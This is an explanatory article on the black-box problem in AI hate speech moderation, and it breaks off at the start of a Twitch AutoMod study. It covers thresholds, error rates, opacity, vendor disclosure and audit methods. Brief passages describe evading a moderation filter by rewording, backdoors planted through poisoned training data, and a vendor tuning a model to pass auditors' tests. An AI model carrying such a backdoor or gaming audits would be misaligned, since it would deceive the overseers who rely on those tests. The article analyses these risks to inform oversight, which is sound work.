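# The Black-Box Problem in Hate Speech Moderation by Closed AI Models

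## How an AI model decides whether a post is hate speech

Content moderation means finding and acting on posts that break the law or a platform's own rules. Hate speech is one of the harder things to moderate, and platforms now leave much of this work to AI models, including large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these models are closed, meaning that their owners withhold the training data and the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output). Everyone else can at most send the model text and read its answer. Someone whose post is removed may have no way to find out why, and the platform that removed it may not know much more. This is the black-box problem in hate speech moderation. Guidance for platforms is still being developed. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced new research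 on the subject by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

Platforms are turning from human reviewers to large models because human review is expensive, hard to scale and bad for reviewers. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes contract moderators with severe mental health problems who earn as little as $1.80 an hour. Another reason is language coverage. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. However, Meta staff complained that these systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

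### What counts as hate speech

Hate speech ordinarily means abuse of a group, or of a person as a member of one, over something like race, religion or gender. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition that covers any communication that attacks or demeans people because of who they are. International law has no universal definition, so platforms, software vendors and researchers write their own.

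Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy covers direct attacks on people over a "protected characteristic" such as religion, disability or sexual orientation. It mostly excludes attacks on concepts and institutions, so users may usually express contempt for a religion's doctrine, but not for its followers. OpenAI draws a similar line in the moderation service it offers to developers. It classifies hateful content about chess players, for example, as harassment rather than hate speech because they are not a protected group. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, uses a broader concept, toxicity, in its Perspective service. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective scores attacks on identity separately.

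A few invented comments show how these definitions differ. "You're an idiot, and so is anyone who agrees with you" is toxic, but it attacks no protected group. "Sorry, no Catholics in this building" is polite, but Meta would ban it as a call for exclusion. "My landlord actually wrote 'no Catholics'. Shame on him" repeats the offending words to condemn them, which researchers call counter-speech. A gay man who introduces himself as "an old queer" is using a reclaimed slur, a word once used to insult his group that its members now use for themselves. Meta allows both counter-speech and reclaimed slurs when the speaker's intention is clear, but may remove the post when it isn't. Judging that intention depends heavily on facts about the speaker, which the text often lacks.

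A post can also be hateful without containing slurs or threats. Hartmann and colleagues use the term "implicit hate speech" for prejudice that a writer conveys through stereotype, sarcasm or metaphor, sometimes without naming the group. Such posts contain few keywords that a model could use to identify them.

Some definitions of hate speech differ in substance as well as wording. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2025), definitions tend to focus on the speaker's intention, the content itself or the effect on the victim. A post can therefore be acceptable when judged by intention but count as hate speech when judged by effect. The same disagreement appears in the datasets of labelled posts that engineers use to train and test their models. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) examined 135 of these datasets and found that 71 adopted an earlier definition, 41 stated their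 own and 23 reported none.

Platforms also change their definitions of hate speech after models have been trained. In January 2025 Meta rewrote its policy, and Fortune (2025) reported that users could now call gay people mentally ill on its platforms. Meta's public change log shows that the earlier version listed "mentally ill" among banned insults. A model trained on labels from December 2024 would still have flagged those posts in February, even though the new policy allowed them.

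### One post, from rule to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a local news site runs a story about a grocer who has hired two Muslim cashiers, and a reader comments, "Funny how the till comes up short whenever one of them is on shift." The site's written policy bans accusations of dishonesty on the basis of religion. A person who has read the story would probably call the comment a violation. But if the site's software sends the comment to a model without the story, the input doesn't show that "them" refers to the Muslim cashiers.

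The model returns a hate score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence that a text belongs in a category. Jigsaw's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion, treats a toxicity score as a prediction of how many readers would find a comment toxic, so 0.8 means eight in ten. Under either definition, a middling score does not mean that a post is moderately hateful. A vicious comment in obscure code may score low because the model has low confidence that it is hateful.

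A platform acts on a post when the model's score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. Suppose two sites rent the same vendor's model, and it gives the same comment a score of 0.62 on both. The owner of the first site has set the threshold at 0.5, so the software removes the comment. The comments editor of the second has set it at 0.8, so the comment stays up. The vendor supplied the model but chose neither threshold. A reader who saw only the outcomes would conclude that the two sites disagreed about hate speech, even though the comment received the same score on both.

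Products that use the same scoring service, Perspective, have had different default thresholds. Gravity Forms' *Moderation Add-On Settings Reference*, for a tool that screens entries in website forms, gives a default toxicity threshold of 0.5. Older documentation for Coral, comment software for news sites, gives 0.8. A site owner who never opens the settings page in effect lets the software's maker choose the threshold.

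Platforms also choose what to do with posts that score above the threshold. In the system Meta (2022) described, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. Other platforms hold a post back temporarily, hide it in some countries or put a warning on it. Coral gave commenters a warning and a chance to rewrite, and passed the comment to a moderator if the new version still scored too high. Some sites send human moderators only the posts that score close to the threshold, where the model is least reliable, and let software handle the rest. OpenAI advises customers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions. On an older page, Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, recommended against automated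 moderation altogether because the models made too many errors.

The first site should tell the commenter that it has removed the comment and under which rule. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give such notices. The commenter can then appeal, perhaps by arguing that the comment was a joke, and this may be the first time a person looks at the comment beside the story. On the second site, there is no decision to appeal, but a cashier who reads the comment can report it.

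### Two kinds of error

A moderation system can make two kinds of error: flagging a harmless post (a false positive) or missing a hateful one (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system flags, which measures over-moderation. The false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that it misses, which measures under-moderation.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, as some invented figures show. Of 1,000 comments, 100 are hateful. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 80 of the hateful comments and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, for a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%. At 0.8, it flags 50 hateful comments and 18 harmless ones, so the false negative rate rises to 50% and the false positive rate falls to 2%.

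At the lower threshold, the false positive rate is 10%, yet 90 of the 170 flagged comments, more than half, broke no rule. This happens because harmless comments far outnumber hateful ones, so even a small share of them is a large number. Precision, the share of flagged posts that do break the rule, can therefore be low even when both error rates seem acceptable. Anyone reading a platform's accuracy claims needs to know which of these figures the platform is reporting.

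A badly placed threshold can also make a model look worse than it is. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection with a lot of implicit hate. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its scores still ranked the statements fairly well. Its area under the curve (AUC), which measures ranking across all possible thresholds, was 82.9%. This means that a randomly chosen hateful statement scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful statements but also flagged more harmless ones.

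Every threshold trades missed hate speech against wrongly removed posts, so choosing one means deciding whom to burden. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg (2025), announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. He called this "a tradeoff" in which Meta would catch less bad content but take down fewer innocent people's posts. A later Meta report, covered in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, showed action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the lowest figure since 2018. It is impossible to say how much of that fall came from the threshold, because Meta had loosened its rules and cut back its proactive searches at the same time.

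### Three kinds of system

Most moderation models today start with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict words in vast amounts of mostly unlabelled text. This teaches it patterns of language, including hateful ones. The systems in use differ in what engineers do after pretraining.

A trained classifier is a model that engineers adapt to one job. People label thousands of posts as hateful or harmless, and engineers train the model further on those posts, a step known as fine-tuning. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that labelling is slow and that older classifiers often miss sarcasm and coded language. Wisniak (2025) observes in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* that most such classifiers learn from people's labels and never from the text of the policy. If the labellers misread a rule,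 the classifier learns their misreading.

A vendor rents out such a model through an online service called a moderation API. The customer sends a text and gets back labels or scores in categories the vendor has defined. These categories may not closely match the customer's own rules. Meta, for example, protects refugees from the most severe attacks, while OpenAI's hate category lists nationality and ethnicity but not refugee status. The scores can also change over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns customers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. A comment that scores 0.62 this year could score 0.48 next year, and a site that removes comments scoring above 0.5 would then leave it up, even though the site hadn't changed its settings.

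The newest approach, known as policy-as-prompt, uses a general language model, the same kind that writes emails and computer code. The operator gives the model the written policy and a post, and asks whether the post breaks the policy. The model can return a label alone or a label with reasons. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy, without a new round of labelling. The policy's wording also affects the results. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks existing definitions into 14 elements, such as the target and the potential harm, and tests three language models with definitions of varying detail. The choice of definition changed how well the models classified posts, but the effect differed from model to model, so a platform has to test each model rather than assume that a more detailed definition will give better verdicts.

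In practice the categories overlap. OpenAI built its current moderation service on GPT-4o, a general language model. Large platforms also combine models, because a large model is often too slow and expensive to run on every post. Kath and colleagues describe a system in which small, fast models sort most posts and a language model handles the unclear ones.

Any of these systems can use a closed model or an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download and run. A site can keep a fixed version of an open-weight model on its own computers, so a vendor's upgrades won't change it, though the training data may still be secret.

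### Who runs what

When a small site rents a closed model, responsibility is divided between the vendor and the site. The vendor chooses the training data and the categories, and decides when to update or withdraw the model. The site writes its own rules, sets the threshold, chooses the penalty and answers complaints. If a user asks why a comment scored 0.62, the site does not know, and the vendor has probably had no contact with the user.

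The planned closure of Perspective shows how much control the vendor keeps. In 2021 the service handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the New York Times. Jigsaw will close it on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not directly help customers move. A site that switches to another vendor will have to find new thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

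A large platform such as Meta has its own staff write the policy, train and test the models, and make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. Meta can look inside its own models, which its users and most outside researchers cannot do. Companies that adapt another firm's language model with fine-tuning or a prompt fall between Meta and these outsiders. So do start-ups that resell adapted models, which add another party between the user and the people who trained the model. In 2025, Wisniak found hardly any public information about who was using language models for moderation, so users often could not tell which of these arrangements was used to judge their post.

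## What "black box" means, and what is hidden from whom

People call a moderation model a black box for several reasons, and removing one can leave the others. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. First, a company or state may deliberately keep a system secret. Second, people without technical training may be unable to read it, even with full access. Third, machine learning systems can be hard for anyone to understand because of how they work and the scale at which they run.

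Hate speech moderation today needs a slightly different division. Technical illiteracy matters less, because a user who can't read code can ask someone who can. Deliberate secrecy now has two sources, the vendor that trained the model and the platform that uses it. Burrell also wrote before platforms built on models pretrained on vast amounts of text, and nobody can trace those models' prejudices to a source. There are therefore four kinds of opacity: the vendor's secrecy, unknown pretraining data, the illegibility of the weights, and institutional opacity, where the platform does not disclose which model, prompt or threshold it uses.

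### Four kinds of opacity

A vendor can hide the weights, the labelled posts, the instructions it gave the labellers and which version is running. Jigsaw, for example, retrained its Perspective model without a change log, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. When researchers rescored a widely used set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net drop of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each text. The published documentation omitted this limit, so sites that sent longer comments could not learn from it that the rest was ignored.

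Researchers could measure Perspective's biases but not explain them. In one test, the service scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. It also flagged African-American English too often. The cause might have been the labellers' backgrounds, their instructions or the choice of texts. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Jigsaw did not document who the labellers were or how they worked. Jigsaw could presumably settle much of this by publishing its records.

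Publishing the pretraining data would reveal less. A pretrained model has absorbed stereotypes from an enormous number of web pages, and no one can trace a particular one to a single page. Text missing from the data also affects the model. Google and DeepMind reported using Perspective to remove text it scored as toxic from pretraining data. Because Perspective over-flagged African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, the filter removed a disproportionate amount of that language, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting models understand it less well. If such a model now misreads a reclaimed slur, the cause may be that an earlier closed model filtered out relevant text years ago. Most platforms that use language models fine-tune one of a small number, as Wisniak points out, so a choice made in training one model can affect moderation on many sites.

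The weights are unreadable in a different sense. An engineer with full access can print every number in a model and follow the arithmetic that turned a comment into a score of 0.62 without finding anything that resembles a reason. If the system used a list of banned words instead, the engineer could point to the word that triggered the removal.

Institutional opacity concerns facts the platform already has. Someone at the news site in the earlier example chose the threshold of 0.5, and the site could publish that number at any time. Even the vendor may not know the threshold, since a company that sells scores doesn't necessarily learn how its customers use them.

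When a small site rents a closed model, the people involved typically know the following:

| | User | Researcher | Regulator | Platform | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vendor's secrecy** | Knows nothing | Can test inputs and outputs | May have power to demand records | Knows what the vendor publishes | Knows |
| **Pretraining data** | Knows nothing | Can only guess from the model's behaviour | Could see the data but not trace a verdict to it | Knows nothing | Holds the data but cannot trace a verdict to it |
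| **Illegible weights** | Cannot see them | Cannot see them | Could obtain them but not read a reason from them | Cannot see them | Can experiment on them but not read a reason from them |
| **Institutional opacity** | Often does not know that a model was involved | Knows what the platform publishes | May have power to demand records | Knows | Often does not know |

### Cases that test the distinctions

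Suppose a forum runs Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight model for screening text, on its own computers. The model takes its rules from a prompt, which the forum keeps secret. Anyone can download the same weights, but nobody outside the forum can reproduce a verdict without the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues observed in 2026 that with such models, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition of hate speech, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. A user of this forum therefore knows much less about why a post was removed than the phrase "open model" suggests.

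A second forum uses a closed model but publishes its policy, its exact prompt and the name of the model. A user can read the rule and argue that the comment didn't break it. A researcher can submit the same prompt to the same model and see whether the verdict recurs, at least until the vendor changes the model or any hidden instructions it adds to every prompt. Neither can learn how the model applied the rule. The verdict may have depended on the accusation of theft or on the word "Muslim". For someone who wants to appeal, the second forum is still more open than the first, even though its model is closed.

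The research institute Ai2 publishes the weights, training data and training code of its language model OLMo. A researcher could search the data for a slur and count its abusive and friendly uses. Those counts would suggest where the model might go wrong, but the researcher could not deduce from them how it would judge a given post.

Openness does not remove bias either. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for public competitions. Its makers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the commenter's tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. The warning helps sites decide to send such posts to a human reviewer, but it does not make the model fairer.

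### Human moderators are opaque too

Nobody can inspect a human moderator's brain either. Human moderators also stereotype, according to earlier research cited in Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit, and biased people's labels pass their bias on to models. Platforms often hire moderators through outside contractors, so users don't know who made a decision or what instructions that person had. If a closed model replaces such a team, users may lose very little transparency.

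A supervisor can ask a human moderator whether she had read the news story before she judged the comment about the cashiers. She may misremember or tidy up her reasoning afterwards, but she can usually say what she saw, and a follow-up question may expose a misunderstanding. A classifier that returns only scores can't answer such questions. A language model will answer them, but its answer may have little to do with what produced the verdict.

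People are also easier to correct on a single point. A moderator who learns that "queer" can be a self-description will probably be more careful with other reclaimed words, while a model's response to correction is less predictable. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the security of open language models, reports that light repairs such as fine-tuning often fail to remove a security flaw and sometimes only conceal it. A prejudice learned in pretraining could be just as hard to remove. In any case, a site that rents a closed model can usually only move the threshold or, if the service accepts a prompt, rewrite the prompt.

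Human moderators also have a limited advantage over models when it comes to responsibility, because a moderator can lose her job for repeated carelessness, while it makes no sense to punish a model. The advantage is limited because a badly paid contractor is the wrong person to blame for a platform's mistakes, and the platform chose the rules and the workload whether it used people or software.

In one respect, models are easier to study than people. A researcher can send a model 10,000 posts, swap "Muslim" for "Christian" in each, and see which scores change. Human moderators would get tired and soon notice what the researcher was doing.

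### What vendors disclose

Vendors of moderation services publish a fair amount about their categories but much less about their errors. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public internet text, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. It gives a performance figure for each category, including 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for threatening hate. The figure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises, across all thresholds, how well a model catches hateful posts without flagging harmless ones. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of hateful posts in the test set, so the figure is hard to judge without knowing that share. The tests date from September 2024. What Burrell calls technical illiteracy still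 matters here, because an ordinary user cannot interpret the published figures.

OpenAI admits in the same document that the model may be biased in how it treats demographic groups, and describes a partial remedy. Engineers filled sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with a group to make hateful examples, or with an object such as "black blanket" to make harmless ones. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised an earlier version's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. But OpenAI gives no false positive or false negative rates for any group, so a site with many Muslim users can't find out from the document how often the model wrongly flags posts about Islam. The service returns a true-or-false flag for each category, but OpenAI does not publish the cut-offs behind it, according to a user in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*.

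Microsoft gives no accuracy figure for its service, Azure AI Content Safety. A 2024 version of its *Transparency Note* says that accuracy depends on each customer's use and data. It tells customers to measure their own error rates, check whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, and have people review decisions. It also leaves customers to explain to users why a post was removed. They may find that hard, given that the note treats "you are an idiot" as correctly flagged for hate, although the insult names no group and does not seem to fit the note's own definition. Microsoft's 2026 documentation does name the eight languages in which the company trained and tested its text models, and warns that error rates may differ in others.

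Hartmann and colleagues also found little basic information about the models when they compared five commercial services for their 2025 audit. Three services gave no date for their model, and only one named the type of model. Customers get more control over the settings than information about the model. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, invites them to choose their own thresholds for its toxicity detector.

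Jigsaw disclosed more than most vendors. It published training comments and evidence of bias in its own model, Perspective, including an early finding that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because of this openness, and that the amount of criticism is not evidence that it was worse than services nobody can inspect. A vendor that saw this criticism might well decide to publish less.

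The developers of general language models, which moderation increasingly depends on, have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although the researchers had changed the indicators and made several stricter, which may explain some of the fall. Training data was among the most opaque topics. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows six companies, including Google and OpenAI, with no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

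No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This is a serious gap for moderation because many hate speech test sets are public, and a model trained on the answers will appear more accurate than it is.

### The owners' case for secrecy

Owners have a practical reason to fear evasion. A harasser who could run the model at home and knew the threshold could reword a threat until it scored just below that threshold before posting it. In the research that Zingg and colleagues reviewed, attacks that use a model's weights can outperform attacks that only query it, and some evidence suggests that access to a model's safety filters also helps attackers. But anyone can already send text to OpenAI's free moderation service and read the scores, so secrecy slows a patient harasser but doesn't stop him. A platform could also publish its error rates while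 keeping its threshold private, and the error rates would help him very little.

Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding a model's weights or full training recipe, because a competitor could use them to copy an expensive product. It doesn't justify withholding the error rate for posts about Jews or the dates on which the model changed, since neither would help a competitor copy it. Most companies also seem free to disclose more than they do. IBM scored 95 in the transparency index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency. IBM sells mostly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do.

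Privacy is a better argument for secrecy. Collections of hate speech contain real people's posts, and documenting the labellers properly would mean recording their backgrounds and beliefs. Hartmann and colleagues want far more openness but accept this argument. In 2026 they released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, with identifiers but without the texts. Secrecy protects privacy imperfectly, since researchers have extracted training data from closed models just by querying them. Secrecy also protects the owner, because anyone can search published data for copyrighted or personal material and use what they find in a lawsuit.

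The security argument against releasing a model's weights is that people who download them can cheaply remove the safety training, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. This matters little for a classifier that returns only scores, because tampering with a copy just makes it worse at detecting hate speech. It matters more when a platform moderates with a general language model, because people could use the same weights to write abuse.

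### What openness leaves to trust

Even if a developer published everything, users would still have to take its word that the published data produced the published model. Zingg and colleagues explain this by comparing language models with open-source software. Anyone who doubts that a program came from its published code can, with suitable tools, rebuild the program and compare the two copies bit by bit. There is no practical way to do this for a large model. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training, and because the process is not exactly repeatable, a second run on the same data would almost certainly produce different weights.

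Reading the data would not rule out tampering either. A few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. In a moderation model, a backdoor might let through any post containing a certain phrase. Researchers have developed ways to verify training, but these have worked only on models far smaller than the leading ones. Another method runs training inside secure hardware, but users then have to trust whoever vouches for the hardware, typically the chip's manufacturer.

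This argument is sound, but it applies mainly to dishonest developers. Many of the known faults in hate speech models look more like the result of carelessness, and a careless developer has little reason to publish false data. Researchers can also test downloaded weights without trusting any claims about where they came from, and can repeat the test on the same version years later. Perspective's users could never repeat tests this way because Jigsaw did not let them stay on a fixed version. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that open models allow many more checks than closed ones, and recommend no single level of openness for every use.

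Few popular models are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. In the transparency index, open-weight developers scored higher on average than closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. A platform that switched from a closed service to one of their models would still know little about the pretraining data.

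Platforms that stay with a closed model can still make their own part of the system visible. In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, Pinacho-Davidson (2026) argues that companies building on a rented model cannot demand proper scrutiny of it, and proposes focusing audits on the application instead, including its prompts, logs and effects on real users. For a comment section, that could mean saving the prompt, score, threshold, date and model name with every removal. The model's weights would remain unreadable, but the site could, without the vendor's permission, tell a commenter which rule and settings led to the decision.

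## What outsiders can find out by testing a closed model

A system's auditability is the extent to which outsiders can check how it behaves and whether the company's claims about it are true. Researchers who cannot see inside a closed model can still run a black-box audit, in which they send the model posts and study how it responds. Anyone with an account can run one on a moderation API without the vendor's help, so these audits can supply some of the error rates that vendors leave out of their documentation.

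### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor writes inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as some of the activations, which are the numbers a model computes on the way from a post to a score. White-box access gives the auditor the weights and all the activations, and lets them train the model further to see what changes. "Outside-the-box" access covers the information around the model, including training data, code, internal test results and details of how a company uses the model.

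An auditor with Perspective's weights but no documents could run any experiment on the model and still not learn who had labelled its training comments. The documents would show the labellers' instructions, but an auditor with nothing else would have to trust that they described the model actually running. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum for an audit because it yields evidence about the specific system in use. Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough, which is compatible with Cen and Alur's position.

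Some kinds of black-box access reveal more than others. A moderation API returns a score, so an auditor can see that changing one word moves a comment's score from 0.62 to 0.58. On a platform that only removes a post or leaves it up, the auditor wouldn't see that change unless it moved the score across the removal threshold.

### Five million queries to five services

In 2025, Hartmann and colleagues published the broadest black-box audit of commercial moderation so far. They sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, between March and August 2024. The results therefore describe the services as they were then. The researchers ran their first two experiments twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

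They used four English-language datasets of posts that people had already labelled. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments from news sites, and HateXplain contains short, mostly explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate. The table gives each service's false positive rate, then its false negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
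|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| **Google** | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| **Microsoft** | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| **OpenAI** | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | – |
| **Perspective** | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

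The table omits OpenAI's result on ToxiGen because the published accuracy and error rates contradict each other.

On Civil Comments, Google's service missed almost no hateful comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Perspective had the opposite problem on ToxiGen, where it missed many hateful posts but flagged few harmless ones. A lower threshold would have helped Perspective catch more of the hateful posts. Changing Google's threshold would have helped much less, because its service often scored harmless comments higher than hateful ones, and no threshold can correct that order. This misordering is reflected in Google's AUC on Civil Comments, which was 67.4%, against 97.2% for Perspective.

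Perspective's AUC of 97.2% on Civil Comments is consistent with Jigsaw's documentation, which reported figures between 97% and 99%, but Jigsaw also published that dataset. Perspective's AUC fell to 70.2% on HateXplain and 73.9% on SBIC. Jigsaw's figure was accurate for comments like the ones it had worked with, but a site with a different kind of discussion would have been wrong to rely on it.

The auditors' choices affect these numbers too. Each service returns several scores, and Google's include topics such as religion, health and politics. The auditors decided which categories matched each dataset and used the highest score among them, so a broader selection would have produced more flags. They report that Google's false positive rate stayed high across several configurations. For the overall comparison on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, they also kept only posts that every labeller agreed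 on. That makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the borderline posts, where the services probably make the most mistakes.

### Errors by group

The results differ widely between groups, which the averages don't show. ToxiGen contained 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half harmless, and Google's service flagged 385. Even if it caught all 200 hateful statements, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, or 92.5%. The researchers put the rate as high as 99% for statements about Jewish or disabled people. At these rates, a Jewish forum that removed everything the service flagged at that threshold would have lost almost all the harmless posts its members wrote about themselves as Jews.

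Hartmann and colleagues also calculated an AUC for each group, after mixing posts about that group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, Google's AUC was 41% for disabled people and 49% for Jewish people. An AUC below 50% is worse than random ranking, because it means harmless posts tended to score higher than hateful ones. Amazon's ranged from 68% to 86% on the same dataset. Across the audit, moderation was most accurate for posts about women.

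Comparisons like these can mislead if the posts about one group are harder to judge, for example because they contain more sarcasm or more quarrels over what counts as an insult. To avoid this, the researchers kept the sentence the same and changed only the group.

### Changing one word

The researchers listed 34 identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslims" and "women", and paired each with a counterpart for a dominant group, such as "straight", "Christians" and "men". They swapped the terms to create 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts from HateXplain. If a service treats both groups alike, the two versions of a sentence should get the same score.

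Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. The minority term did not always score higher, since "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" 0.33. The largest and most consistent penalty was for LGBTQ terms. Sentences containing "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight". With a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of that size could get a harmless sentence flagged by raising its score from 0.30 to 0.54. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this experiment.

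The method could not support a conclusion about disability, because the templates contained no sentences about it and HateXplain supplied only 31. Some swaps also change more than the group named. One real post complained that the Muslim world was "ripping" off Christians, and the swapped version had Christians cheating Christians, which no one would write. A difference in score between the two versions may reflect the odd sentence as much as any prejudice.

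A vendor can also train its model on the kind of sentences auditors use. OpenAI added template sentences to its training data before this audit, which may have improved its service's results. A model trained that way could pass a template test and still penalise the same words in ordinary conversation. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that a developer who knows what auditors will ask can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

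### Crediting each word with part of the score

Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP to find out which words led to wrong verdicts. SHAP divides a model's score among the words of a post according to what each word adds. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players in the same way. To measure what each word adds, the software removes words by replacing them with a neutral marker.

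An invented two-word comment, "Gay wedding", scores 0.60. With both words covered, the score is 0.05. With only "gay" visible it is 0.45, and with only "wedding" visible it is 0.10. Uncovering "gay" therefore adds 0.40 to the score if it is uncovered first and 0.50 if it is uncovered second, and its credit is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives "wedding" a credit of 0.10. The two credits add up to 0.55, the difference between the score with both words visible and the score with both covered.

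For a comment of *n* words, the credit φ of word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and f(S) is the score when only those words are visible. The first bracket makes every order of appearance count equally. A 20-word comment has 2²⁰ possible combinations of visible and covered words, just over a million, so in practice software estimates the credits from a sample. Even so, the researchers could afford to analyse only the misclassified posts from two datasets. That took more than a million queries, and for Perspective and Microsoft it meant two weeks of continuous requests.

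Of the 50 words that contributed most to harmless ToxiGen posts being wrongly flagged by Google, 26 were identity terms. In the hateful posts that services missed, the influential words were often pleasant, such as "lucky", "brave" and "health". A post calling a group lucky to live on other people's taxes would plausibly be scored as less hateful because of the word "lucky".

Two of the researchers then read a 5% sample of the errors, 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives, and sorted them by apparent cause. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's false negatives, and another 8% to 15% referred to the group by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar insult. The researchers used the SHAP results to choose a category for each error, so their sorting cannot independently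 confirm that SHAP had found the right words.

They also disagreed with some of the original labels. Between 7% and 12% of each service's supposed misses did not look hateful to them, and they judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the datasets' labels. Labeling errors could not explain Google's result for Jewish people, but they matter when two services or two groups differ by only a few points.

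Casper and colleagues are sceptical of explanations that rely on queries alone, because these often fail to identify which features of an input caused the output. SHAP measures how the score changes when words are removed, which leaves gapped sentences unlike anything a user would post. The swapping experiment found the same pattern in complete sentences, which supports the SHAP results for words such as "gay", but there is no second test for "lucky".

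### Testing a live platform

A moderation API is only one part of a platform's system. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested a complete system, AutoMod, which filters live chat on the video-streaming platform Twitch. They surveyed 43 large platforms for one with adjustable filters where they could post hateful messages without exposing ordinary users. They chose Twitch, where they could open their own channels and keep everyone else out.

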